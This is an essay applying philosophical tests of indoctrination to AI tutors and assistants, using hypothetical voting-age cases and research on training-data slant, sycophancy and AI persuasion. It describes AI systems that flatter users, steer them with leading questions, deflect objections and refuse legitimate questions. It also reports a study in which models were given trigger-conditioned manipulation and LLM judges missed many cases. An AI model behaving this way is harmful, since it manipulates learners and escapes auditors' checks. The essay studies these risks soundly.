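# Can AI tutors and assistants indoctrinate? Tests from the philosophy of education applied to AI

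## What indoctrination is, and how an AI system comes to influence beliefs

Indoctrination is, roughly, teaching or other influence that leaves a person's beliefs insulated from evidence. Philosophers of education dispute every attempt to make this definition more precise. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, found that most of them agree that the word is pejorative and that it should be defined by contrast with something viewed favorably, such as education. They disagree about which feature distinguishes the two.

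Concern about indoctrination in schools and churches is old, but it now extends to AI systems because people learn from them and ask them for advice. An *AI tutor* is a system set up to teach, usually with instructions on how to help a learner. An *AI assistant* is a general conversational system that answers questions, advises and carries out tasks. A pupil can ask either one the same question. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites recent surveys in which a majority of students regularly use AI tools to learn. Qadir and Mumtaz also collected 72,178 comments under 73 AI-generated debate videos from two YouTube channels with about 100,000 subscribers each. The number of comments is a poor measure of how many people learned from the videos, but the videos dealt with religion, ethics and philosophy, where accusations of indoctrination have long been common.

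### The history of the word

"Education" and "indoctrination" were near synonyms until about the 1910s. *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007) draws here on an earlier history by Mary Ann Raywid, who found a 1901 dictionary that defined indoctrination simply as instruction or formal teaching. In 1909 the American educationist Ellwood Cubberley could openly write that schools should "implant" Anglo-Saxon ideas of law and order in the children of immigrants. The philosopher John Dewey and the Progressive education movement objected to that kind of schooling, which Dewey was complaining by 1915 bred docility and submission. Over the following decades, their pejorative use of "indoctrination" became the standard one. In 1937, however, the Catholic educator W. I. McGucken argued that nobody minds when schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table, so he saw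 no reason to apologise for doing the same with religion.

McGucken's multiplication table came up repeatedly in the later debate. In the 1960s and early 1970s, analytic philosophers, who work by breaking concepts into their parts, made the difference between teaching and indoctrinating a topic in its own right. John Wilson and R. M. Hare argued about it in 1964, Thomas Green and Ivan Snook also contributed, and by 2007 Lang's bibliography on the subject listed about 150 articles and books. The debate produced four tests for indoctrination.

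### The four tests

Under the *intention test*, influence is indoctrination if the teacher intends pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". Lang credits Snook with the best-known version of this test. Casement gives the example of a teacher who teaches that one race is genetically inferior, knowing that science contradicts this, in the hope that the class will accept it uncritically and so help keep the ruling group in power.

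Under the *method test*, influence is indoctrination if it produces belief by bypassing the learner's assessment of reasons. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* describes compulsory classes in which the instructors teach that God exists and penalise any student who questions it. Those students may come to believe it without having been allowed to weigh the reasons.

Influence is indoctrination under the *outcome test* if it leaves the learner closed-minded about the belief. A belief is *closed-minded* if its holder ignores or dismisses relevant challenges to it, and *evidence-responsive* if its holder would strengthen, weaken or drop it as the relevant evidence changed. Pupils who learn that the Earth is round, never hear what flat-earthers say, and dismiss any challenge are indoctrinated on this test, even though their belief is true. Ranalli allows that indoctrination of this sort may be harmless.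 Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, adds that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

Under the *content test*, influence is indoctrination if it presents doctrine, ideology or unproven claims as settled. Wilson's measure was whether any sane and sensible person, shown the relevant facts and arguments, would have to accept the belief. A civics teacher who tells the class that only one system of government is workable fails the test. Drilling a class in the seven times table passes, because the test concerns only what is taught, not how it is taught.

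Judges have to apply some version of these ideas, and they do not always separate them. A father in Belfast challenged the Christian religious education and collective worship at his daughter's primary school because he did not want her to learn Christianity as absolute truth. The lower courts found that the school did not convey the material in an "objective, critical, and pluralistic" manner, but the Court of Appeal held that the state was not pursuing indoctrination because the parents had a right to withdraw her. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision (*In the matter of an application by JR87 and another*, 2025), holding that a state pursues indoctrination if its schools do not teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way. The court inferred the aim from the manner of teaching, an approach that is useful for judging an AI system whose intentions are hard to determine.

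### Who controls what an AI system teaches

In a classroom, the question of indoctrination usually concerns one teacher. An AI tutor's influence comes from decisions that different people made at different times, and the person who wrote its instructions may never have met the people who chose its training data.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, its *training text*, much of it from the web, and it picks up the slants of that writing along with the facts. The developer, the company or institute that makes the model, chooses which sites to copy, what to filter out and how much of each language to include. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of open-source models and classified its political leaning. All the datasets leaned left, and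 the political stances in the text correlated strongly with those in the models' behaviour. The correlation was already present in most *base models*, which have been through only this early stage, and it persisted through later training. This does not prove that the text caused the models' slant, but the correlation appears so early that it is hard to attribute the slant entirely to what developers do afterwards.

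Developers do not control what other people publish, including articles from state media, which are outlets that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examines 118 million such articles and finds that in several languages with little text online, state media account for a substantial share of all web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. Developers can still choose what to train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team filtered Russian-language text by topic before training its model. The team reasoned that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on certain subjects, which creates a false appearance of consensus. That is a sound reason to filter, but filtering is still a decision about which opinions a model will learn from, and a pupil who later uses the model cannot easily tell that anyone made it.

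In the next stage, the model produces several answers to one request, people or another AI system mark which is better, and the model is trained further to favor the kinds of answers that score well. The developer writes the raters' guidelines. If the developer also uses feedback from the approval buttons in its products, users influence the training too. Training on ratings is one way a model can develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If raters favor answers that tell them they are right, the training rewards such answers, even if nobody intended that.

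Some developers add *character training*, which rewards a model for answers that show traits the developer has chosen, such as curiosity, warmth, or even-handedness on political questions. A few employees can therefore decide how a very large number of people hear about a disputed subject.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation begins. It is added after training and takes almost no effort to change. The developer may write it, or a business or school that builds on the model may do so. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024) uses only a few lines to cast the model as a strict Socratic philosopher who must reply to each student with one brief question. The researchers told a comparison tutor to discuss the same questions with no specific intention of helping. Teachers can have this control too.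 In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers configure educational chatbots, about 12 of them talked about balancing students' access to the AI against their own control over its help, and one expected the teacher to define the context or the standard in advance.

The last influence is the product built around the model. The company that sells it, which may not be the developer, picks the tutor's name and voice, decides whether it remembers earlier conversations, and chooses which documents it searches before answering. The choice of documents can matter a good deal. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also tested systems that look up articles before they reply, and found that looking up state media aimed at foreign audiences especially widened the differences between answers in different languages. Qadir and Mumtaz treat names and voices as deliberate design choices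 that invite users to see understanding where there is none. They report that novices tend to rely on such systems too much and experts too little, and cite reviews in which people following mistaken AI advice were 26% more likely to decide wrongly. Much of the older research behind their argument concerns aviation and other work where an answer can be checked, so it applies to moral and political questions only by analogy.

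With control spread out like this, there may be no single indoctrinator. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) criticises earlier accounts for considering only the indoctrinator and the person indoctrinated. It proposes that indoctrination can come from a system in which several actors with authority help to produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. Although the paper is about education policy, its definition fits a chain of developer, rater, school and product company fairly well, since each might contribute a little without noticing the combined effect.

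### One question, four replies

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an AI tutor whether the voting age should be lowered to 16. She is inclined to think it should. One reply rarely settles anyone's opinion permanently, so suppose also that the tutor handles every such question in the same style all year.

The tutor might argue only one side, saying that people of 16 can work and pay tax, that voting young builds a habit, and that the objections are feeble. It might give a balanced survey of the best arguments, with fairness and habit on one side and maturity and independence from parents on the other. It might ask leading questions, such as whether it is fair to tax people who have no vote, and then whether she would like strangers to make her decisions for her. Or it might flatter her by saying that her view is unusually mature and that most adults have not thought about it so carefully.

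| Reply | Intention test | Method test | Outcome test | Content test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided case | Depends on why someone set the tutor up this way | Indoctrination: it withholds the opposing reasons | Indoctrination if she stops listening to the other side | Indoctrination: it presents a disputed view as settled |
| Balanced survey | Not indoctrination | Not indoctrination | Usually not, but possible | Not indoctrination |
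| Leading questions | Indoctrination if the prompt's author wanted her agreement whatever the evidence | Indoctrination: the questions do the steering | Indoctrination if she can no longer take objections seriously | Not indoctrination: the tutor asserts nothing |
| Flattery | Not indoctrination if nobody meant to fix her view | Indoctrination: praise replaces reasons | Indoctrination if the view hardens | Doubtful: the view was hers already |

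Even in the most familiar case, a tutor that argues only one side, the tests for indoctrination give different results. A school might have set up the tutor this way as debating practice, expecting pupils to argue back. Casement imagines a human teacher who argues, as devil's advocate, that those who kill should be killed, and some of his pupils simply believe him. Defenders of the intention test have to say that no indoctrination took place. Casement says it did, because of the effect on the pupils. The tutor's wording also matters. If it adds that only people who despise the young could disagree, it has supplied what Ranalli, in *Closed-Minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), calls "epistemically insulating content", meaning a belief that comes with a warning that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously.

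A survey of different views could indoctrinate pupils even if it is meant to be balanced. Casement describes a teacher who sets out three views of stealing and tries to favour none, but her own opinion shows through, and some pupils adopt it out of awe for her. An AI tutor that uses slightly warmer words for one side could have the same effect on a pupil who thinks the machine knows best.

The tests' results differ most when the tutor asks leading questions. The tutor never states a doctrine, so there is nothing to object to under the content test, and a transcript might even pass for good teaching. Yet each question leaves the girl only one comfortable answer. Green thought indoctrination succeeded only when people mistakenly believe they hold their views on evidence, and a pupil who has been led to a conclusion is quite likely to think she reached it alone.

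A tutor that flatters has no position of its own. It would call one pupil mature for supporting votes at 16 and a classmate mature for opposing them. It is hard to identify anyone who intended either belief, but both pupils may become less willing to change their minds. Siegel quotes Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who trace closed-mindedness to "excessive emotional attachment" to the truth of a belief, and praise for holding an opinion could plausibly create that attachment.

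The tests also require different evidence. A transcript is usually enough to judge method and content. To judge intention, somebody has to examine the system prompt and the training choices, and ask the people responsible for them what they were meant to do. To judge outcome, somebody has to return to the girl, perhaps months later, and give her a good argument against her view.

Content serves below mainly as a warning sign of indoctrination. Ranalli still counts the content theory as popular, but Wilson, who started with it, later conceded that intention and method might also be necessary. That leaves four positions on AI. The first is that intention decides, so the question is whether a person or company meant users to believe something whatever the evidence. The second is that method decides, so the reply itself is what to examine. The third, which Casement and Siegel lead toward, is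 that outcome decides, whatever anybody meant. The fourth is that the charge of indoctrination does not fit AI. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel argues that whether students were indoctrinated is the wrong question even in ordinary classrooms, because so much of what forms a mind is nonrational anyway. Hand, in *Does indoctrination still matter?* (2025), defends the older consensus that indoctrination is a real vice, and one peculiar to teaching.

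## The intention test: can a system without intentions indoctrinate?

Philosophers devised the intention test for teachers, who have intentions and can usually say what they are. It is far from clear that a language model has intentions, and the people who trained it may never have thought about the pupil using it. Whether such a system can indoctrinate depends partly on what counts as an intention and partly on whether indoctrination requires one.

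### Snook's definition

Ivan Snook gave the test its standard wording in 1972. He wrote that a person indoctrinates a proposition, or a set of them, "if he teaches with the intention" that pupils believe it "regardless of the evidence" (quoted in Burtt, 2007, *Intention Is Not Enough*). Peterson (2008) explains in *Indoctrination in education* that, on Snook's account, a teacher intends this result if she desires it or foresees that it will follow from her teaching. A result that she could have foreseen but did not does not count as intended.

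Snook took the foresight clause from the law. He held that a prisoner who blows up a wall to escape, knowing that the blast will kill a guard, intends the guard's death even though he only wants to get out. Peterson accepts the principle but points out that the prisoner would be guilty of murder anyway, because he killed someone while committing a felony. Snook limited the clause to results of moral concern, since it would be odd to say that a man who uses an IBM typewriter intends to add to IBM's profits, even though he foresees that he will.

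Paul O'Leary noticed that believing something "regardless of the evidence" could mean believing it without evidence or despite the evidence. The second reading is more useful for AI, since nearly everybody takes some facts on trust from whatever they use to look things up.

Snook's main argument for the test concerns blame. He grouped "indoctrinate" with "murder", "lie" and "steal". A boy who tells a caller that his mother is out, when she is home, hasn't lied if he believed what he said, because he didn't mean to deceive. Snook reasoned that indoctrination must also be intentional, since we want to hold someone responsible for the harm it does to pupils, and nobody deserves blame for a result they neither wanted nor foresaw. The test also explains why a teacher who tries and fails to make a class dogmatic has still done something wrong.

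The intention test also spares unlucky teachers. *What Is Indoctrination?* (Beddor 2023) describes a palaeontology teacher who goes through the evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, considers other explanations and answers every question. Fred, a pupil, becomes dogmatic about the asteroid anyway because he thinks it is a cool idea. The teacher clearly has not indoctrinated Fred. On Snook's account, this is because she neither wanted him to ignore the evidence nor foresaw that her lesson would make him do so.

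### Three systems that discuss the voting age

Three imaginary AI systems show how the definition works outside the classroom.

In a hypothetical case, a campaign group gives schools a free AI tutor (the "campaign tutor"). Its system prompt instructs it to persuade every pupil to support votes at 16 and to deflect objections.

The leaning assistant is a company's general assistant that also favours votes at 16, though nobody chose that view for it. During training, raters gave slightly higher scores to answers on that side, and the model picked up the lean.

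Another company trains a chat app, "the engagement app", to keep people talking. People stay longer when the app agrees with them, so it tells one pupil that she is right to want votes at 16 and her classmate that he is right to oppose them.

### When only people have intentions

The simplest answer is that none of the three systems can indoctrinate, because a language model has no intentions. This follows from Snook's wording, which concerns a person who teaches, but it is of limited use. A textbook full of propaganda has no intentions either, and people who object to one also ask who wrote it.

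A second answer is that the intention belongs to the developer or deployer, and the AI is only the means. This easily fits the campaign tutor. Wanting pupils to agree would not be enough, since someone who prompted a tutor to argue for votes at 16 and answer every objection properly might only want to persuade. But the campaign tutor was told to turn objections aside, which suggests that whoever wrote the instruction wanted pupils to keep the belief whatever the evidence. Tasos Kazepides later objected to the intention test that nobody can be certain what a teacher intends. Snook had already argued that people who do wrong are seldom the best judges of their own conduct (a man who was unfaithful may say he "had a fling"), and that outsiders can infer the intention from how and what someone teaches. For the campaign tutor, outsiders have more direct evidence, because the instruction is written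 down.

The leaning assistant is a harder case. At first nobody wants the lean or knows about it, so on Snook's definition nobody is indoctrinating. Now suppose the developer asks the assistant about the voting age several thousand times in different wordings and finds that the answers favour one side. The developer also knows from its own research that many pupils accept such answers and later dismiss any argument against them. It releases the model anyway. The developer does not want anyone to be dogmatic about the voting age, but under the foresight clause it still intends that result, because it foresees that the assistant's answers will make some pupils dogmatic.

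Peterson's defence of Snook against another critic supports this reading. Walter Feinberg thought it unreasonable to accuse only one of two teachers who use the same methods, teach the same content and get the same results. Peterson argues that Snook's view would require other educators to tell the innocent teacher what her lessons are doing to her pupils. If she then changes nothing, we may conclude that she intends the result. A developer's own test results serve as that warning, but only if they show both which side its answers favour and whether those answers make people less willing to think again. A developer that has measured only the first could fairly say that it expected pupils to argue back.

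Someone could avoid foreseeing any results by never running the tests. Peterson closes this gap by also counting results that a reasonable person would have foreseen. She compares this to negligence. Someone who cleans a loaded gun in a crowded café is responsible when it goes off, even if he never thought of the danger. Her classroom example is a teacher who insists to seven-year-olds that Betsy Ross sewed the first American flag. Children of that age believe what teachers tell them, and the teacher ought to know that.

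Snook refused to go this far. He feared that all teaching would count as indoctrination, since anyone can foresee that some pupils will turn dogmatic. Peterson answers that the dogmatism has to result from the teaching, and that a teacher who takes reasonable precautions does not indoctrinate. Her version stretches "intention" to cover negligence, which most people would contrast with it, and it is rather harsh on the teacher with the flag. It still seems the better rule for AI companies, because they can run tests that no teacher could and so have much less excuse for ignorance.

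All this assumes that a company can have intentions, as the philosopher Peter French argued. In an example that Peterson recounts, three employees of Gulf Oil vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. Whatever their private reasons, the decision follows company procedure and serves company goals, so French attributes the intention to the corporation. Velasquez disagreed, holding that a corporation has no mind and that talk of its intentions is shorthand for the people who knowingly brought the result about. Suppose one team at the developer measured the lean, another studied the effect on pupils, and a manager who had read neither report approved the release. French could still say that the company knew, while Velasquez would have to find a person who knew.

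The engagement app fits the second answer least well. Snook's definition requires a proposition that somebody intends pupils to believe, but the app's maker wants attention and has no opinion about the voting age. One could apply the definition pupil by pupil and say that the company foresees each one clinging to what she already believed, but it is a stretch to call that teaching, since the app only repeats the pupil's own opinion.

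### Goals in the system itself

A third answer is that the AI has intentions of its own, in a functional sense. On this account, a system has an intention, whether or not it is conscious, if its training or instructions direct it toward a result and it changes its means to reach that result. A thermostat would hardly qualify, because it has only one thing to try. A tutor behaves much more like someone with an aim if it starts with an argument about taxation, switches to one about fairness when the pupil is unmoved, and then resorts to praise.

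The campaign tutor could easily meet this standard. The leaning assistant probably does not, because a habit of warmer wording is not yet an aim. We could test this by blocking the habit, for example by instructing the assistant to use neutral wording, and seeing whether it finds another route to the same conclusion. The engagement app has a goal and adapts to each user, but its goal is more conversation. If disagreement kept pupils talking longer, the app would disagree with them. Any dogmatism is a by-product, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the app to foresee it.

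This answer has the advantage that it applies even when nobody at the company would recognise the aim as their own. But it doesn't serve Snook's purpose in asking about intention, which was to know whom to blame, because a tutor's ability to adjust its arguments doesn't make it something we can appropriately blame.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) use "intention" in a similarly loose way. They define *hidden intentions* as covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. Someone may have planted the pattern, or it may have emerged from training. They describe ten categories of hidden intentions and assign each a goal.

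| Category | What the replies do | Goal the researchers assign |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedge, with phrases such as "some experts believe" | Avoid accountability |
| Authority bias | Claim expertise or give fake citations | Reduce scrutiny |
| Safetyism | Refuse legitimate questions or moralise about them | Limit risk to the institution |
| Simulated consensus | Suggest that most people agree | Create pressure to conform |
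| Unsafe coding | Offer quick but insecure code | Put convenience before security |
| Commercial manipulation | Promote products without saying so | Influence purchases |
| Political manipulation | Play down opposing views while sounding neutral | Influence political attitudes |
| Selective personalisation | Mirror and flatter the user's beliefs | Keep the user engaged |
| Emotional manipulation | Use fear, guilt or false intimacy | Bypass rational scrutiny |
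| Disinformation and bias | State false or slanted claims with confidence | Influence beliefs and decisions |

The leaning assistant would fall under political manipulation, and the engagement app under selective personalisation. But the goals in the right-hand column are the researchers' interpretation. Limiting risk to the institution is a company's goal, and a confident falsehood may just be an error.

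To show that the categories occur in real models, Srivastav and colleagues gave three models five prompts for each category and had human annotators check the replies. Every model produced at least one reply that fitted the category under test. When a user admitted to ordering a family-size pizza for himself, for example, Grok 3 described him as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". That is unpleasant, but one reply cannot show that a model was pursuing a goal. The researchers claim only that such replies exist, not that they are common.

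Their main experiment tested whether an auditor could spot these patterns. They set up two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, to show a given pattern only when a particular topic or context came up. They collected replies to 4,000 prompts, half of which contained the trigger, so they knew which replies were manipulative. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by keeping the manipulation overt and within a single reply. Simple classifiers did badly when a pattern appeared in a context they had not seen in training. The researchers then used ten larger language models as judges.

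The judges did fairly well when the researchers told them which category to look for. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative replies and o3 missed 22%. Without that hint, GPT-4.1 missed 20% and o3 missed 52%. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% without the hint, but it also flagged 66% of the harmless replies. Giving a judge all ten definitions at once helped somewhat, though o3 still missed a third.

The bigger difficulty is that manipulation may be rare. Suppose that 100 replies in every 10,000 are manipulative, and that GPT-4.1 is told which kind to look for. At its average error rates, it would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The newest judge that Srivastav and colleagues tried, GPT-5.4, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies. Later models may well do better, but false alarms will still outnumber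 correct flags whenever manipulation is much rarer than the judge's mistakes. The researchers add that there is no settled account of what a non-manipulative reply looks like, so an auditor has no standard to compare against.

This weakens Snook's suggestion that outsiders can infer an intention from methods and content, at least when they have only transcripts. An auditor who suspects a hidden aim needs the system prompt, the raters' guidelines and the developer's test reports. A consistent lean on a known topic is easier to find, because anyone can ask the system the same question a few hundred times. Doing so can show that the lean exists, but not whether anyone intended it.

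### Indoctrination without the intention to indoctrinate

Casement thought the debate had focused too much on the teacher. Besides the devil's advocate whose pupils believed him, he imagines a lesson on the American Civil War in which the teacher discusses whether slavery was wrong and the class comes away convinced that white southerners are bigots. The teacher did not intend this and probably does not know it happened. Casement still calls it indoctrination, because the lesson led pupils to accept, uncritically and as certain, a belief that is false or open to question. The leaning assistant does nearly the same thing when a pupil who asks for help with a civics essay also absorbs a view about the voting age.

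J. P. White, who defended the intention test, warned that without it a teacher might be indoctrinating whenever she did anything. Casement suspects that people raise this objection because they do not want to find indoctrination everywhere, and he does not think a definition should protect them from finding it. If the pupils end up in the same state, he would rather speak of two varieties, one intentional and one not. He still requires a teacher who means to affect the learner somehow, if only by teaching. An AI system could not meet that requirement alone unless it had intentions of some kind. The people who built the campaign tutor and the leaning assistant to inform pupils would meet it on behalf of those systems, but the maker of the engagement app may never have meant to convey anything.

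Burtt reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a teacher with strong religious views who sincerely believes that all possible evidence supports her. She doesn't want anyone to ignore evidence, but she decides what the class will consider and how to frame it, and her pupils end up unable to take contrary evidence seriously. A developer that believes its politics simply reflect the facts could have the same effect on users without wanting them to ignore evidence. Peterson objects that, on accounts of this kind, we can never be sure whether a pupil's dogmatism came from the teacher. Burtt answers that we are just as unsure about what teachers intend. He would ask whether a teacher's conduct, over a long relationship, tends to give pupils the habit of believing things for reasons other than evidence.

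Beddor turns that thought into a definition. His example is Mark, a committed Marxist who teaches political philosophy and has no wish to indoctrinate anyone. Mark glosses over the problems with Marxism, presents its rivals unflatteringly and subtly mocks pupils who criticise it. For Beddor, someone indoctrinates if he leads a person to hold beliefs dogmatically, and does so in a way that *systematically tends* to make people dogmatic. Mark's teaching meets both conditions. The palaeontology lesson does not tend to make pupils dogmatic like Fred, so his teacher does not indoctrinate by this definition, and Snook's test is not the only one that clears her. A companion lecture, the University of Florida's *What is to be done?*, adds that a teacher's habit can be as slight as a look of disgust when a pupil voices a certain idea.

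This definition suits AI well, because tendencies are much easier to see in a model that answers the same question thousands of times than in a teacher with 30 pupils. But the definition concerns a tendency to produce dogmatic belief, so researchers have to study the users as well as the answers.

The other two accounts move from the teacher to the institution. In *Educational Institutions and Indoctrination* (2023), Christopher Martin argues that an educational institution indoctrinates when it uses its authority to support a norm that some belief should be exempt from challenge "just because it is belief P". He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that public discussion must be open to everyone on equal terms, and he calls the result of such indoctrination "a closing of the public mind". Martin has schools and universities in mind, but a company that runs a widely used tutor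 has comparable authority. If it told the tutor to treat votes at 16 as beyond discussion, it would meet his definition. An unplanned lean would not, because favouring a view is different from ruling out challenges to it. Nor would the engagement app, which shields everybody's opinions without favouring any of them. Martin's definition still involves intention, but it is the institution's rather than the teacher's, since the institution acts *in order to* support the norm.

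Rebecca Taylor's system-based account, in *Indoctrination and Social Context*, best fits the engagement app. On that account, reinforcing closed-mindedness is enough for indoctrination, so it does not matter that the pupil held her opinion before she opened the app. Taylor also holds that closed-mindedness threatens understanding as well as knowledge, which is a reason to worry even when the opinion is true. However, her account applies only to actors with authority. It is not obvious that a chat app has any, though a tutor assigned by a school surely does.

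Pavel, on the Blog of the APA, finds accounts like Taylor's more promising than the rest but doubts that anyone could apply them neutrally. Tracing what each student has heard from family, school and community would be an enormous task, and the same lesson might indoctrinate one student and not another. She also suspects that closed-minded attachment to individual liberty would worry people less than closed-minded devotion to a religion, and nothing in the definition explains the difference. An AI company's records might help with the first problem, but not with deciding which kinds of closed-mindedness to worry about.

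### Who is answerable

If an AI system could indoctrinate only through its own intentions, and it has none, then nobody is responsible for indoctrination in any of the three cases. A developer might still be responsible for carelessness, but on that view carelessness is a different and usually less serious charge.

If the intention belongs to the people behind the system, whoever wrote the campaign tutor's prompt is answerable, and so is a school that read the prompt and installed the tutor anyway. The developer of the leaning assistant becomes answerable when it learns how the lean affects pupils or, on Peterson's version, when it should have found out. Junior staff who act under orders are harder to judge. Peterson imagines a teacher who drops a picture book that includes families with two mothers or two fathers, because a new school rule forbids such books and she could lose her job. Peterson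 thinks the pressure makes her less blameworthy, but that she still acts intentionally. An engineer who releases the leaning assistant on a manager's orders is in much the same position.

If the system itself has the intention, nobody can usefully punish the indoctrinator. People can retrain it or take it out of service, as OpenAI did with an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, which Srivastav and colleagues mention endorsed hugging a cactus. Any blame falls on whoever set the goal or failed to check what the system had learned.

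If indoctrination does not require intention, a pupil can be indoctrinated without anyone being to blame. On Taylor's account, everyone with authority who contributed shares responsibility. Peterson, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, argues that people can have a responsibility to change a school that indoctrinates even when the fault cannot be traced to any one of them. For the leaning assistant, most of that responsibility would fall on the developer, who can measure the lean across all the answers and retrain the model, while a rater sees a small share of the answers and a teacher sees one class.

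## The method test: does the AI give reasons or get around them?

The method test depends only on whether the influence gets around the learner's assessment of reasons, not on anyone's intentions. Ranalli calls this the Rationality-Bypassing Theory and associates it with the philosophers John Kleinig and Michael Merry. A well-meaning teacher can therefore fail the test, and so can a chat app whose maker has no opinion about its users' beliefs.

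### The bypassing theory

Kleinig may not fully accept the method test. *Indoctrination and other pedagogical faults*, a set of University of the West Indies course notes on his work, quotes his definition of indoctrination as teaching that leaves beliefs "no longer open to full rational assessment". This is close to the outcome test because it describes the pupil after the teaching. Kleinig thought that anyone who asks why certain methods are objectionable ends up talking about their results.

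But a method can be wrong even when its result is acceptable. Suppose two pupils come to believe that the voting age should be 16, and both would still listen to a good objection. One weighed the arguments. The other adopted the belief because her tutor praised her whenever she leaned towards it. Both cases pass the outcome test, but the second pupil still has grounds for complaint, because her tutor managed her when she was able to think about the question. Ranalli puts this in terms of respect, and says it seems wrong to bypass students' rationality when they can evaluate the belief for themselves.

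This is the best argument for the method test, because it makes the wrong depend on how the tutor treats the pupil, whatever she ends up believing. Even Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who define indoctrination by the closed-minded belief it produces, describe the wrong in similar terms. Notes from a Pomona College class quote them as saying that a teacher who exploits her power to instil such belief violates "the intellectual self-rule that befits rational beings".

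The method test needs an exception for drilling, or every teacher who drills the times tables will count as indoctrinating. David Cooper proposed that a non-rational method indoctrinates only if a rational one was available. Callan and Arena answered that this exception doesn't cover the teacher, since she could teach the tables entirely by multiplicative reasoning, though it would be tedious, and nobody blames her for drilling instead. More likely, nobody minds because a child can check seven times seven with counters, whereas many of the things an AI tells people about politics are much harder to check.

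### Arguments as grounds and as armour

Callan and Arena's main objection to the method test is that skilled indoctrinators give reasons. In a passage Ranalli quotes, they say that "the most flagrant indoctrinators will frequently appeal to chains of reasoning". Religious and political indoctrination often includes the standard arguments against each heresy, so pupils learn to defend the doctrine and answer its critics. These pupils have reasoned a good deal, but most people would still say they had been indoctrinated.

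Defenders of the theory can reply that an argument may serve only to protect an existing belief from objections, rather than as a ground for it. An argument is a ground for a belief if the argument's failure would weaken the belief.

The campaign tutor, whose prompt tells it to persuade pupils that 16-year-olds should have the vote and to deflect objections, shows the difference. Suppose it argues that people who pay tax should have a vote, and a pupil replies that tourists pay sales tax and nobody wants them to vote. A tutor that had offered the argument as a reason for its view would admit that the objection weakened its case a little. The campaign tutor keeps bringing up new arguments and sounds as sure as before. The pupil picks up a stock of answers but also learns that nothing she says can count against the conclusion, so she never reasons about whether it is true.

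The drawback of this reply is that a single answer looks the same whether the tutor offers it as a reason for a belief or as a way to shield the belief from criticism. To tell the difference, somebody has to argue back. This is awkward with a human teacher, but an auditor can refute an AI tutor's arguments one by one in thousands of conversations and record how often it concedes. That shows how the tutor argues. The outcome test covers whether a pupil then uses the arguments to shield her own beliefs.

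### Six channels of influence

An AI can change someone's mind through at least six channels, and one reply may use several of them.

| Channel | What a tutor that favours votes at 16 might do | Does it engage the pupil's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and argument | Give turnout figures from a country that lowered its voting age | Yes, if she can question them and the tutor responds |
| Volume of claims | List 40 facts in a quarter of an hour | Partly: each is something to weigh, but she cannot weigh them all |
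| Apparent authority | Cite experts, or speak as though it were one | Yes if the expertise is real and relevant; no if the tutor fakes it |
| Rapport and flattery | Tell her that her view is unusually mature | Flattery bypasses it; rapport may only make her readier to listen |
| Framing and omission | Say that the present rule "silences the young", and leave out the objections | Only on the part of the question she gets to see |
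| Repetition | Bring up the cause in unrelated lessons all year | No: hearing a claim again adds no evidence for it |

### Which channels change minds

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

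A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried, and moved opinion by 10.6 points. Two strategies that work through values and rapport, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade mainly by knowing its users intimately.

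Training mattered more. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from 100 times the computing power. On the method test, the selection procedure is worrying however large or small its effect, because it doesn't favour a sound argument over an unsound one that works equally well.

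The conditions that persuaded best also tended to produce the most fact-checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The more persuasive conditions were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

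*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a later round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made more claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

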